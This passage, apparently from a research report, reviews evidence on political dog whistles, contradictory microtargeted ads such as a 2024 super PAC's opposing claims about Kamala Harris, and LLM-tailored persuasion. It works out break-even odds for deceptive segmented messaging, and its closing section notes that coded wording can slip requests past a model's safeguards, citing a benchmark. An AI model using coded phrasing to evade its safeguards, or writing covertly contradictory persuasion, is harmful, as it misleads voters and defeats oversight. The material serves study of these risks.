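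The Conversation's *Claims of ‘anti-Christian bias’ sound to some voters like a message* (2025), written by three of the researchers, describes the first two experiments. Participants read either nothing or a short passage about one group's fear (white, Black or Christian Americans) that bias against it was increasing. Everyone then estimated how much bias each group faces. White Christians who had read about anti-Christian bias saw more anti-white bias than those who had read nothing, but Black Christians showed no such difference.

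In the other two experiments, participants read an interview with a fictional local politician who named anti-Christian bias, anti-white bias, religious freedom or the economy as the most pressing concern. White Christians expected the politician who spoke about anti-Christian bias to care more about anti-white bias, and fight harder for white people, than the one who spoke about the economy. But they found this politician less offensive than one who complained about anti-white bias directly.

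Black Christians also found the complaint about anti-Christian bias less offensive than the openly racial one. But they too thought the politician would fight for white people and was unlikely to fight for Black people. In an interview with UW News, *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024), Al-Kire said that Black people "still recognize that it's a dog whistle," even though they do not equate anti-Christian bias with anti-white bias.

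So the out-group is not unaware of this appeal, at least among Black Christians, but the sender can still plausibly deny much of it. A sender can therefore benefit from indirect wording even when outsiders decode it. The break-even calculation has to allow for the fact that they usually punish a coded phrase less than the same message stated outright.

The researchers asked participants directly whether the politician would be concerned about bias against white people, which may have suggested the idea to them. Still, those who read about the economy got the same question and gave different answers. The larger limitation is that participants judged what a politician cares about, not whether they would vote for one. Al-Kire also says the experiments could not show intent, and gives the example of former vice president Mike Pence, who is probably just trying to talk about Christians.

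Albertson thinks the term "dog whistle" is wrong when outsiders hear the message. In a 2020 article for The Conversation, Albertson argues that Donald Trump's rhetoric reverses the idea, with the out-group noticing a hidden meaning while the intended audience takes the words literally. One poll found that 86% of Democrats but only 13% of Republicans thought Trump was racist. Albertson's reading is possible, but a supporter who recognized the racial meaning and liked it would be unlikely to tell a pollster that Trump was racist.

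### How well senders judge who will notice

Psychologists call the task of saying different things to two groups at once the multiple audience problem. In 1990, John Fleming and colleagues found experimentally that people could convey a message to their friends while hiding it from another audience that received the same communication. Friends have an advantage because they share memories and jokes with the sender, who can allude to them.

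*Mixed Messages*, a related paper by Fleming and Darley, connects the problem to research showing that observers tend to assume people's attitudes match their outward behavior. This assumption helps the sender, because an outsider who takes the surface message as sincere will not look for another.

Van Boven, Kruger and colleagues (2000), in *When Social Worlds Collide*, tested how well people could keep up different identities for different people, or pass information to one person while hiding it from another. People did fairly well, but overestimated how well they had done. If politicians make the same mistake, outsiders will notice some codes that the politicians expected them to miss. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a code is accidental just because it is obvious.

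These experiments concern messages that a sender wants friends to recognize. They do not bear on covert appeals like the Horton advertisement.

### The dispute over implicit racial appeals

Mendelberg's theory of the Horton advertisement predicts that an implicit appeal, which uses an image or an associated phrase and avoids words like "Black," will make racial resentment count for more in white voters' decisions. An explicit appeal should fail because voters notice that it is racist and restrain themselves.

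Researchers call the effect racial priming, and measure it with an equation such as

*support* = *a* + *b* × *cue* + *c* × *resentment* + *d* × (*cue* × *resentment*).

Here *cue* is 1 for people who saw the racial cue and 0 for everyone else. The size of *d* measures priming, which is how much more strongly resentment predicts support among people who saw the cue. A message can have a large *d* without changing average support if it moves resentful and unresentful people in opposite directions. Under Mendelberg's theory, *d* should be large for implicit messages and close to zero for explicit ones.

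One of the strongest results comes from an experiment that Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White ran during the 2000 campaign, described in Mendelberg's *Racial Priming Revived*. They made a fictitious advertisement in which George W. Bush promised to cut "wasteful government programs," and varied the pictures. Among people who saw no advertisement, racial resentment had no significant effect on candidate choice. Among those who saw the complaints about waste paired with images of Black people, candidate choice differed by 62 percentage points between the least and most resentful participants.

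Huber and Lapinski (2006), in *The “Race Card” Revisited*, ran a much larger test, with two experiments and more than 6,300 respondents. Their implicit advertisement attacked welfare and showed a Black woman receiving it. The explicit one used the same image and also said that too many recipients, "especially blacks," were taking advantage. Respondents tended to reject the explicit message, but the implicit message was no better at priming racial resentment. Huber and Lapinski attributed the difference from Mendelberg's results partly to education. They argued that the theory requires the same voters to reject open racism and to have resentment that a cue can activate, but that these are different groups of people.

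Mendelberg replied in 2008 with three criticisms. The first was about whether participants noticed any difference between the messages. Huber and Lapinski had checked this by asking whether it was good for democracy that groups run "these types of ads," a vague question about something else. Answers to the implicit and explicit versions differed by only 6 or 7 percentage points.

The second criticism was that many participants may never have seen an advertisement. The study reached people at home through WebTV, an early system for using the internet on a television. In an earlier study that Huber and Lapinski cited for their procedure, technical problems kept 62% of people (4,614 of 7,464) from seeing the advertisement. If the same share missed the advertisements in this study, a real effect of 10 points would have been measured as about 4 points.

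Third, Huber and Lapinski had asked about racial attitudes immediately before showing the advertisement. The questions may have made everyone think about race, including people in the control group, so the advertisement may have had little additional effect.

The second criticism is serious but probably cannot explain the result by itself. Shrinking an effect to 38% of its size reduces statistical power about as much as cutting the sample to 14% of its size (0.38 squared). That would leave the equivalent of about 900 people, still more than the median sample of 289 in the studies that Mendelberg lists on the other side. The question-order problem is harder to dismiss because a larger sample doesn't fix it.

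Mendelberg also argued that the failure was an anomaly, because racial cues had affected opinion in 17 public opinion experiments with over 5,000 participants. One of the 17 is the survey from the 1988 election, which was not an experiment. Most of the others compare a Black face with a white face, or a coded phrase with no phrase. They are good evidence that racial cues affect opinion, but they include no open cues, so they cannot support the theory's claim that hidden cues work better than open ones.

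White's *When Race Matters and When It Doesn't* (2007) compares coded racial appeals with explicit ones in two experiments. In the first, participants read about a politician who opposed the Iraq war because it discriminated against African Americans, because it took money from programs for the poor, or for a reason unrelated to race. Among white participants, only the version about the poor made anti-Black feelings matter more to their opinions. In the second, the politician advocated food stamps. The phrase "inner city families" had the same effect on white participants, but "black and Hispanic" families and "poor" families did not, even though mentioning the poor had worked as a racial cue in the first experiment.

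Black participants responded in almost the opposite way. The explicit version most strengthened the link between their feelings about Black people and their opinions, presumably because supporting one's own disadvantaged group doesn't violate norms of equality. They also reacted negatively to "inner city." A study of only white readers would have concluded that the explicit wording had no effect.

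Huber and Lapinski replied in *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication* (2008) that the criticisms were unfounded and that the studies supporting the theory had serious flaws in design and execution. In her final reply, *Racial Priming* (2008), Mendelberg conceded nothing about the experiments but listed what the two sides agreed on: racial attitudes shape opinions about policy, messages can prime those attitudes, and implicit messages do so. They still disagreed about whether explicit messages also prime them. The points of agreement matter more to an evaluator, because they mean that a text with no racial words can change how people use their racial attitudes, whether or not an openly racist text would work as well.

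### Racial appeals that no longer need to hide

More recent experiments mostly count against the idea that secrecy is necessary. In *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric* (2018), Valentino and colleagues report four experiments with nationally representative samples. Racial attitudes strongly and consistently influenced people's political judgments, whether the message was explicit or implicit. Many participants recognized hostile content, but it no longer angered or disturbed them. For *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019), Tyler Reny and colleagues ran experiments before Trump's rise and after his 2016 victory, and found that Mendelberg's distinction failed every time for anti-Black appeals.

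Valentino and colleagues think that norms have changed. *Dog Whistles to Bullhorns*, a separate study by Valentino, Newburg and Neuner of campaigns from 1984 to 2016, found more racial rhetoric in 2016 than before. But *The "Racist Card"*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts that recent tests have failed and offers another explanation. Its subtitle refers to accusations of racism losing political power.

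If racial attitudes already have a strong influence before anyone reads the message, *d* will be small even for a well-made covert appeal. An evaluator who finds no priming therefore cannot rule out that the sender attempted one, or that the same message would have had an effect in 1988.

Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer (2019) found that the effect depends on the audience. In two experiments with 1,797 participants, they showed white Americans political messages about welfare or gun control that contained a subtle racial cue, an overt one or none. They had measured racial attitudes two weeks earlier, which avoids the problem Mendelberg identified in Huber and Lapinski's design.

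Subtle cues most consistently moved white liberals with high racial resentment. According to a press report on the research published by Brown University (2019), liberals who had read the implicit message turned most strongly against welfare, compared with the control group. But in an article for TPM, a political news site, Wetts explains that the same group also responded more strongly than any other to the overt message. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that the overt message was offensive, so people can evidently be persuaded by a message they find offensive.

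Wetts says that the researchers did not predict this pattern, so others should test it again. One guess is that conservatives had already heard such arguments so often from their usual news sources that one more made no difference. Wetts also warns against concluding that liberals are the real racists, since most liberals in the study had low resentment and the messages did not sway them.

Pointing out a coded appeal may help less than the Horton case suggested. In two survey experiments, Tokeshi and Mendelberg's *Countering Implicit Appeals* (2015) found mixed evidence that calling an attack "racial" protects the targeted candidate. Giving a credible justification for the candidate's alleged actions worked more consistently.

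### Populist language as a racial cue

A message can also affect attitudes toward minorities without using any phrase commonly recognized as a racial code. The sociologists Bart Bonikowski and Yueran Zhang tested whether complaints about corrupt politicians have this effect. In August 2016 they gave 935 Americans one of three 107-word passages assembled from real political speeches. One discussed, in neutral terms, how hard it is for government and voters to communicate. Another accused Washington elites of serving themselves and their rich friends, without mentioning race or immigration. The last attacked illegal immigrants. Participants then rated various groups on "feeling thermometers" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

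In an early version of Bonikowski and Zhang's *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, people who read the passage about elites gave African Americans an average rating of 69.8, compared with 75.4 in the neutral group. They also gave lower average ratings to undocumented immigrants (34.6 versus 40.1), documented immigrants (67.8 versus 72.6), and Latinos and Asian Americans (each 3.4 points lower). Smaller drops for Muslims and Jews could have been due to chance. On most of these measures, the passage about elites lowered ratings about as much as the openly anti-immigrant one.

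Bonikowski and Zhang mixed phrases from left-wing and right-wing speeches, so the effect does not come from anything distinctively right-wing in the passage. When they asked other people to guess the speaker, the guesses included both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. They explain the effect by suggesting that right-wing politicians had so often combined attacks on elites with attacks on minorities that hearing one brought the other to mind. *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics* (Bonikowski, 2023), the published version, reports the effect only among Republicans and Trump supporters, which fits this explanation. The party difference was less clear in the early version. Democrats who read the passage also rated African Americans lower, and the difference between the parties was significant for only one of eight groups.

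If repeated association is the cause, anti-elite language should have no such effect where politicians have not made the association. The researchers tested this in a second experiment in 2018, with 958 people. They reasoned that left-wing politicians attacked Wall Street and billionaires but had not usually combined this with blaming foreign countries for lost jobs. Among many Democrats, a passage that blamed China and other countries lowered ratings of China, but a passage that attacked billionaires did not.

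This null result is useful, but it leaves room for a modest effect. The early version of the paper reported a test of whether the two groups' ratings were equivalent, meaning no more than 6 points apart. They were equivalent for Mexico, India, Vietnam and Canada, but the test was inconclusive for China, the country that matters most. In the full sample of the first experiment, every significant drop in ratings of minorities was smaller than 6 points, so an effect of that size could have passed as equivalent. It is more reassuring for the theory that ratings of Mexico, India and Vietnam were slightly higher after the attack on billionaires, since a dog whistle should lower them.

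### How large the effects are and when they appear

The experiments use different scales, but dividing each change by the length of its scale makes them roughly comparable.

| Message, compared with its control | Audience | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymn phrase, first impression | Pentecostals who knew it | +0.47 of 4 points | 12% |
| Hymn phrase, vote intention | Pentecostals who knew it | +0.24 of 4 points | 6% |
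| Hymn phrase, vote intention | General sample | −0.14 of 4 points | 4% |
| Openly religious line, vote intention | General sample | −0.32 of 4 points | 8% |
| Attack on elites, warmth toward African Americans | Full sample | −5.6 of 100 points | 6% |
| Attack on elites, warmth toward Latinos | Full sample | −3.4 of 100 points | 3% |

The television news experiments that Mendelberg reviews mostly found effects of similar size. In the largest, with 2,331 people in Los Angeles, a crime story with a Black suspect's photograph moved white viewers' explanations of crime and support for harsh punishment by 4 to 6 percentage points. Some figures are much larger, such as the 62 points in the Bush advertisement experiment, but that figure compares the most and least resentful participants and does not measure the advertisement's effect on the average person.

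It is therefore reasonable to expect one exposure to a coded appeal to shift a susceptible audience by about 3% to 12% of the scale, and other audiences by less. The effects in real campaigns could be larger or smaller. Bonikowski and Zhang expect larger effects outside the laboratory because voters hear political messages repeatedly. But the effects could be smaller because voters also hear the other side and usually know a candidate's party, whereas participants had no prior opinion of Mike Reynolds.

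Audiences were susceptible to these appeals for different reasons. The hymn worked only on listeners who knew it. The racial cues worked only on people who held the relevant attitude and were not already applying it to the question. The attack on elites seems to have worked only on an audience that had heard similar attacks paired with hostility to minorities. Secrecy clearly mattered for religious appeals, where some outsiders disliked the open version. The evidence that racial appeals must go unnoticed to work is now weak, although Al-Kire and colleagues show that indirect wording can still make them less offensive.

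Almost all of this evidence is American. *Coded Appeals and Political Gains* (2024), by Elina Lindgren, Sayeed and colleagues, examines whether politicians in Europe gain political support from racial dog whistles. Senders ultimately care about that outcome, but experiments on racial attitudes often leave it out.

An evaluator can also miss these effects by averaging over the whole audience. Suppose 15% of the audience knows the hymn, 85% does not, and both groups respond as Albertson's participants did. The average first impression of the candidate then rises by 0.15 × 0.47 − 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Almost any study would report that as no effect, even though the average among people who know the hymn rose by nearly half a point.

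## Sending different messages to different audiences

A candidate who quotes a hymn to signal to churchgoers has to hope that other voters miss the reference. A candidate who can send churchgoers a separate message avoids that risk and doesn't need coded language. But recipients have less reason to believe a private promise, because the people who would object to it don't hear it.

### When two audiences keep a sender honest

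*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes this problem with a simple game. Economists use "cheap talk" for claims that are free to make and that nobody can check. In the game, a sender knows which of two things is true, but two audiences do not. Each audience chooses between two actions, and its best choice depends on the truth. The sender can talk to each audience privately or to both in public. An audience should believe a claim only if the sender would have no reason to lie.

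Suppose a candidate for mayor secretly intends to side with either homeowners or tenants, and each group will support a candidate it believes is on its side. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much the candidate gains by convincing an audience of the truth instead of the opposite. A negative number means the candidate gains more by lying.

| Candidate's real intention | Truth to homeowners | Truth to tenants | Truth to both in public |
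|---|---|---|---|
| Side with homeowners | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Side with tenants | −1 | +3 | +2 |

At a private meeting with homeowners, a candidate who plans to side with tenants does better by lying. The homeowners know this, so they learn nothing when a candidate says "I'm on your side." The same is true for tenants at their own meeting. But in public, a lie that wins over one group drives away the other. The candidate does 2 points better by telling the truth, whichever group they plan to side with, so both groups can believe what they hear. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

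More generally, let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the sender's gains from honesty toward homeowners in the two situations, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ the gains from honesty toward tenants. Private claims to homeowners are credible if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both at least zero, and private claims to tenants are credible if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are. Public claims are credible if *v*₁ + *w*₁ and *v*₂ + *w*₂ are both at least zero. So if a sender's private claims to both groups are credible, the sender's public claims are too. The reverse is not true, as the example of the mayoral candidate shows.

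Making a message public can also destroy its credibility. A company might be honest with investors in private about its prospects but always want to discourage a potential rival from entering its market. If investors matter more to the company, the rival can learn something from its public statements, but if the rival matters more, investors can no longer trust those statements either. Farrell and Gibbons call the second outcome subversion. They give letters of recommendation as another example, since these may be less honest if the subject will read them. An evaluator should therefore not treat privacy alone as a sign of deception.

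Publicity produces honesty in the political example only if the candidate has some reason besides votes to want the right people's trust, such as needing their help in office. Suppose the candidate cares only about votes, and homeowners' votes are worth *V* and tenants' votes *W* whatever the candidate really intends. The gain from public honesty is then *V* − *W* for a candidate who sides with homeowners and *W* − *V* for one who sides with tenants. Unless *V* and *W* are equal, one of these is negative, and every candidate will claim to side with the group whose votes are worth more.

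In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested games of this kind in a laboratory. Senders conveyed more information in games where the theory allows credible communication, and adding another audience changed what they communicated.

Online advertising breaks another of the model's assumptions, that audiences know whether a message is private. A homeowner who sees an advertisement on a phone can't easily tell whether tenants are seeing it too, and may trust it as if it were a public promise. Microtargeting means using data about people to choose messages for narrow groups or individuals. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2018) warns that a party could use it to present itself to each person as a one-issue party, with a different issue each time. The paper also points out that microtargeting has benefits. A 20-year-old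 who ignores the news might learn from a targeted advertisement that a party wants to fund universities.

### Opposed advertisements about Kamala Harris

During the 2024 US presidential race, Future Coalition PAC, a super PAC with Republican ties, told Michigan voters that Kamala Harris was a loyal friend of Israel and Pennsylvania voters that she was betraying it. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they operate independently of the candidates.

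It had spent nearly $60,000 on YouTube advertisements in Michigan by mid-September, according to CNN (2024). One ad praised Harris for choosing "the right side" and said that supporters of a free Palestine hated her. Several drew attention to her husband, Doug Emhoff, who is Jewish, and called him her "top adviser." The praise was apparently meant to put Michigan's many Arab and Muslim voters off Harris, since many of them were angry about the Biden administration's support for Israel during the war in Gaza.

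The Pennsylvania advertisements addressed Jewish voters. The Hill's *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel* reported that one asked why Harris had supported denying Israel weapons and why she was "pandering to Palestine." Jewish Insider's *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris’ Israel record* (2024) quoted critics from both parties who considered the strategy cynical.

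Snapchat publishes data on how political advertisers target its users. 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims* used this data to show that a PAC funded by Elon Musk had picked Michigan ZIP codes with many Muslim voters and Pennsylvania ZIP codes with many Jewish voters. The Intercept's *Mitch McConnell Group Funneled Cash to a PAC Pitting Arab and Jewish* (2024) describes a later Pennsylvania advertisement that called Harris "two-faced" and accused her of secretly campaigning for Palestine.

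The same pattern appeared on Facebook and Instagram. The *Final 2024 Report* (2024) from Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship counted 44 advertisements that mentioned a presidential candidate. They cost an estimated $338,578 and were shown about 20.8 million times, though many people probably saw them more than once. The advertisements came from two pages, because the group changed its name to FC PAC in the fall and its original page disappeared. A search for only the old name would have missed much of the campaign. The researchers connected the pages through a shared email address, website and phone number.

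This is unusually good evidence of audience-segmented persuasion. One sponsor made opposite claims about the same person within weeks and chose places where each claim was likely to do damage. Someone who saw only the Michigan advertisements could have mistaken them for Harris's own. According to The Intercept, the group indicated on its campaign finance reports that its advertisements both supported and opposed Harris.

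There is no comparable evidence that the advertisements worked. ZIP codes are a crude way to find people of a particular religion, so many other voters must have seen the advertisements. Donald Trump won both states, but too much else happened in the campaign to infer their effect from the result.

### When the wrong voters see a targeted appeal

Hersh and Schaffner (2013), in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, tested in several survey experiments whether appeals to particular groups win votes. They concluded that voters rarely prefer such appeals to general ones, and that voters outside the group punish the candidate enough to erase any gain.

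*When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011), an early draft of their research, describes one experiment. In October 2010, 2,500 Americans read about Williams, a fictional candidate for Congress who had promised to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Half read that he was a Democrat and half that he was a Republican. They rated how likely they were to vote for him from 0 to 100, although about a third answered "not sure" and are not included in the results.

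The promise to the middle class earned average ratings near 50, while most of the narrower promises earned about 30. Even members of the favored group usually liked the narrower promise no better than the broad one. The clear exception was a Republican's promise to work for religious conservatives, which raised support among born-again Christians by more than 20 points.

The draft's estimates let us calculate how accurate the targeting has to be. For the Republican, the promise to religious conservatives gained about 23 points among born-again Christians and lost about 30 among everyone else. It therefore helps the candidate on average if born-again Christians make up at least 57% of the people who hear it (29.8 / (22.6 + 29.8)). They were 32% of the sample, so broadcasting the promise to everyone would lose the candidate about 13 points on average. Sending it to a mailing list that is 80%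 born-again Christians would gain about 12, so a candidate with such a list has a strong reason to send the promise only to the people on it.

The experiment probably understates how well narrow appeals work, for two reasons. The comparison appeal was to the middle class, and most Americans consider themselves some kind of middle class, so it was a promise to nearly everybody. Williams also made only one vague promise, whereas real campaigns can offer a group specific policies and contact its members repeatedly.

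The experiment also did not test how voters react when they discover that a candidate has made contradictory promises. Participants who belonged to no favored group learned that Williams had promised to help someone else, but not that he had promised them the opposite. Such a discovery may well lose a candidate more votes than an overheard appeal to another group.

### Saying something vague to everyone

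A sender can sometimes satisfy two audiences by telling neither anything. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. Each employee will quit if sure of losing. Suppose each would regret quitting and missing a promotion three times as much as staying and not getting one. Each will then stay if they think their chance of promotion is above one in four. If both think the odds are about even, the boss can keep both by staying silent, while honestly announcing the choice would make the loser quit.

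Vagueness gives politicians a similar option. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested whether voters punish it. In August 2007, a nationally representative sample of 1,001 Americans placed their own views on government services on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease, then chose between pairs of candidates. In a typical pair, one candidate took an exact position, such as a medium increase, while the other wanted to decrease services but did not say by how much. Half the participants also saw party labels.

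Overall, participants chose the vague candidate half the time. The vague candidate did better among people whose own position was halfway between the other candidate's exact position and the middle of the vague range. Of these, 64% preferred the vague candidate when there were no party labels, and 62% did when there were. In a real election, many of these people would be swing voters.

Vagueness did worse when the exact candidate stood in the middle of the vague candidate's range, so that vagueness was the only difference between them. In that case, only 32% chose the vague candidate when there were no party labels. Tomz and Van Houweling also gave the same people matched choices in which the vague candidate took an exact position instead. By this comparison, vagueness gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points without party labels and 2.1 with them. Overall, vagueness seems to have little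 effect on a candidate's share of the vote.

Party labels helped vague candidates because people assumed that a vague candidate from their own party roughly agreed with them, but didn't assume the worst about a vague opponent. A vague statement can therefore leave different supporters with different ideas of what a politician will do, even though everyone received the same words and nobody used a code. An evaluator who compared the messages sent to each audience would find no differences.

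Vagueness does not always help a candidate, however. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* reports an experiment on Harris's unclear health care position during the 2020 Democratic primary. Her vagueness gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals, hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some participants, and made people view her less favorably relative to Trump. Unlike fictional candidates, real politicians have a record, and voters who already know them may suspect that they are being vague to avoid the question.

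A campaign deciding whether to send different messages to different audiences should compare the likely gain with what a single vague message would achieve. The vague message is cheaper to send, and there is no second version for a reporter to find.

### Choosing messages by experiment

Promising to help Latinos is a blunt form of targeting. A campaign can instead test several messages on a sample of voters to learn which works best for whom. This helps only if different messages work best for different groups. Suppose one message about the tram moves homeowners by 6 points and tenants by 2, and another does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, sending everyone the same message moves the town by an average of 4 points, while sending each group its best message moves the town by 6.

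In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues measured how much more persuasive political messages are when they are targeted. They tested advertisements about US policy issues, used machine learning to predict which would work best for each kind of person, and checked the predictions in new survey experiments. When all the messages argued for the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than two simpler strategies, one of which was to show everybody the single best message.

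This is a large advantage in relative terms, but most of it came from one of the two policies studied. Using several facts about a person worked no better than using one. Targeting also helped less when the researchers used it to choose which policy to discuss with each person. A campaign might therefore get most of the benefit of targeting from one fact about each person, such as which party they support.

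Tappin and colleagues chose from finished advertisements, whereas LLMs can write a new message for every recipient. This removes most of the cost of tailoring but does not necessarily make the messages more persuasive.

### Messages that AI writes for individuals

Three papers published in 2024 reached different conclusions about personalized persuasion. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Sandra Matz and colleagues, reports four studies with 1,788 participants in total. ChatGPT wrote messages to suit a personality trait, a political ideology or a set of moral values, on topics from consumer products to climate action. People generally found messages that matched their psychology more persuasive than messages that were not personalized.

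In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also found across four studies that political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality. They describe the effects as "rather small" but argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, improving the match from typical to perfect would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. Going from the worst match to the best would persuade an extra 11,405.

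The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because no campaign would otherwise send everyone the worst possible advertisement. For both figures, the simulation counted participants as persuaded if they rated an advertisement's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale. People can rate an advertisement highly without changing their minds, so the number of votes at stake is probably smaller than these figures imply.

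*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured opinions directly and found no benefit from tailoring. The 8,587 participants gave demographic and political details, which GPT-4 used to write some participants a tailored message on the spot. Others received a message tailored to the wrong details, an untailored message or no message. The correctly tailored messages raised support for a policy by 4.83 percentage points and the untailored ones by 6.20. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .23), so tailoring may not have made the messages less persuasive.

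Conversations might be a better test, because an AI system can respond to a particular person's objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant would move toward its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them.

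An 81% rise in odds would raise a 50% chance of being persuaded to about 64%, so the number of people persuaded would rise by less than 81%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. GPT-4 without personal information had no statistically significant advantage over humans, but that doesn't establish that the personal information made the difference. To establish that, a study has to directly compare the AI with and without the information.

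Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalized persuasion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). Nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Personalizing the conversation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Instructions on how to argue and additional training for persuasiveness mattered much more. The instructions raised a model's persuasive effect by as much as 27%, and the training raised it by as much as 51%.

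In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), Cima, Miaschi and colleagues tested 36 ways of using a version of Llama 2, an older downloadable model, to reply to abusive comments in political communities on Reddit. Some gave the model the preceding conversation, the commenter's past comments or a summary of the commenter's interests and style. In a preregistered experiment, people judged replies more persuasive when a simple prompt combined the conversation with the commenter's history. Several other kinds of personalization made the replies worse.

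Those participants were judging replies to someone else, so the results do not show whether the abusive commenters would have changed their behavior. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment that measured behavior. In it, replies an LLM tailored to the hateful post sometimes increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Format | Basis for tailoring | Comparison | Result of tailoring |
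|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Single message | Personality, ideology or moral values | Message not personalized | More persuasive |
| Simchon and colleagues | Single advertisement | Personality | Advertisement that matched less well | Slightly higher ratings |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Single message | Demographic and political details | Untailored message | No benefit |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Demographic and political details | Human without those details | 81% higher odds of agreement |
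| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | Personal details | Conversation not personalized | Less than 1 point |
| Cima and colleagues | Reply to a comment | Conversation and past comments | Generic reply | Better or worse, depending on method |

Much of the disagreement about tailoring comes from what studies compare tailored messages with. Suppose a well-matched message moves opinion by 5 points, a badly matched one by 3 and a strong general message by 6. Tailoring adds 2 points if a study compares the good match with the bad one, but loses 1 if it compares the good match with the general message. Both results are correct, but a campaign cares mainly about the second, since it could always send everyone the general message.

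How well an LLM tailors a message also depends on which personal data it uses. Age and education only weakly predict which argument will persuade someone, so an LLM that relies on them may fall back on stereotypes. Personality may better predict which style a person likes, though a campaign would first have to infer it. Past comments contain more detail, but an LLM can use them clumsily, as some of the Reddit replies suggest.

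In a conversation, people explain why they disagree, which gives a model information that no profile contains. This could make conversation more persuasive and a profile less useful. If somebody says the tram will be too noisy, the model can answer that objection without knowing the person's age. The *Science* experiments found only a tiny benefit from personalization, as one would expect if the conversation had already supplied most of the useful information.

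Averages may hide effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026), which is not about AI, criticizes research on digital platforms for focusing on average effects. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but did affect turnout in some subgroups.

All these experiments used models weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Newer models can probably write more persuasive messages, both tailored and general, and it is hard to predict which kind will improve faster. For now, there is much stronger evidence that AI can persuade people than that it needs to know who they are to do so.

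### Contradictory messages remain mostly untested

Most of these studies tested tailoring, typically by using different arguments for the same position. They did not test contradictory tailoring, in which the sender tells two groups incompatible things, or concealed tailoring, in which people do not know about a difference that would matter to them. None of the AI experiments tested whether GPT-4 could win over both sides of the Gaza debate by describing the same candidate in opposite ways.

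Taking contradictory positions with different audiences could be considerably more effective than tailoring the arguments for a single position. Some people will dislike a position however well a campaign presents it, but a campaign willing to contradict itself can offer everyone the position they already prefer. The small benefits of personalization in the AI experiments therefore do not show that contradictory messages would also have small benefits.

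Exposure could also hurt the campaign more. Suppose a campaign gains *g* points from sending opposed messages if voters don't compare them, and loses *l* points if they do. The messages help on average as long as the chance of comparison is below *g* / (*g* + *l*). With a gain of 4 points and a loss of 12, for example, that chance must be below 25%.

Telling people that an advertisement targets them may not be enough to remove its persuasive advantage. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies. Advertisements matched to personality kept their advantage even when participants saw a warning. But these warnings reveal only that the message suits the reader. A homeowner who sees one still doesn't know what tenants were told, and seeing the tenants' version might have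 a much larger effect.

Future Coalition PAC had little to lose if voters compared its messages. It was not running for office, and it changed its name, which few people knew. Journalists exposed the contradictory advertisements in September. In October the group received another $2 million from its main donor and $1.5 million from a super PAC aligned with Senator Mitch McConnell, The Intercept reported, and it kept advertising. Voters in Dearborn who saw only the Michigan version might never have seen the news reports.

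## How AI systems come to produce such messages

A campaign that wants to tell homeowners one thing and tenants another can ask an LLM for both messages and get them in seconds. An LLM could also produce such messages without being asked. In all, they can arise in four ways, each of which leaves evidence in a different place.

| Route | Example | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| A person asks for the message | A user requests a leaflet that only hostel opponents will fully understand | The prompt |
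| The model repeats a coded phrase | A model imitating local activists writes "put down roots" | The training text, or earlier text in the conversation |
| The model infers who the reader is and adapts | A chatbot guesses that a voter rents, and talks about rents | Conversations with different voters |
| A campaign tests many versions and keeps the winners | The "roots" leaflet gets the most replies in certain districts | The discarded versions and the test results |

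### When someone asks

Segmented messages are easy to request because each can look like ordinary campaign copy on its own. A user can ask for an email to homeowners on Monday and a text to tenants on Tuesday. The model has no reason to refuse the second request, and it may not have access to the first.

Coded language can also get a request past a model's safeguards. DogBench, a test that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, measures this with 11,150 prompts built from templates, which compare coded terms with explicit ones. The coded terms carried roughly four times the risk of harmful output. (A ratio like this doesn't reveal how common the failures are. It could mean a rise from 1% to 4%, or from 20% to 80%.)

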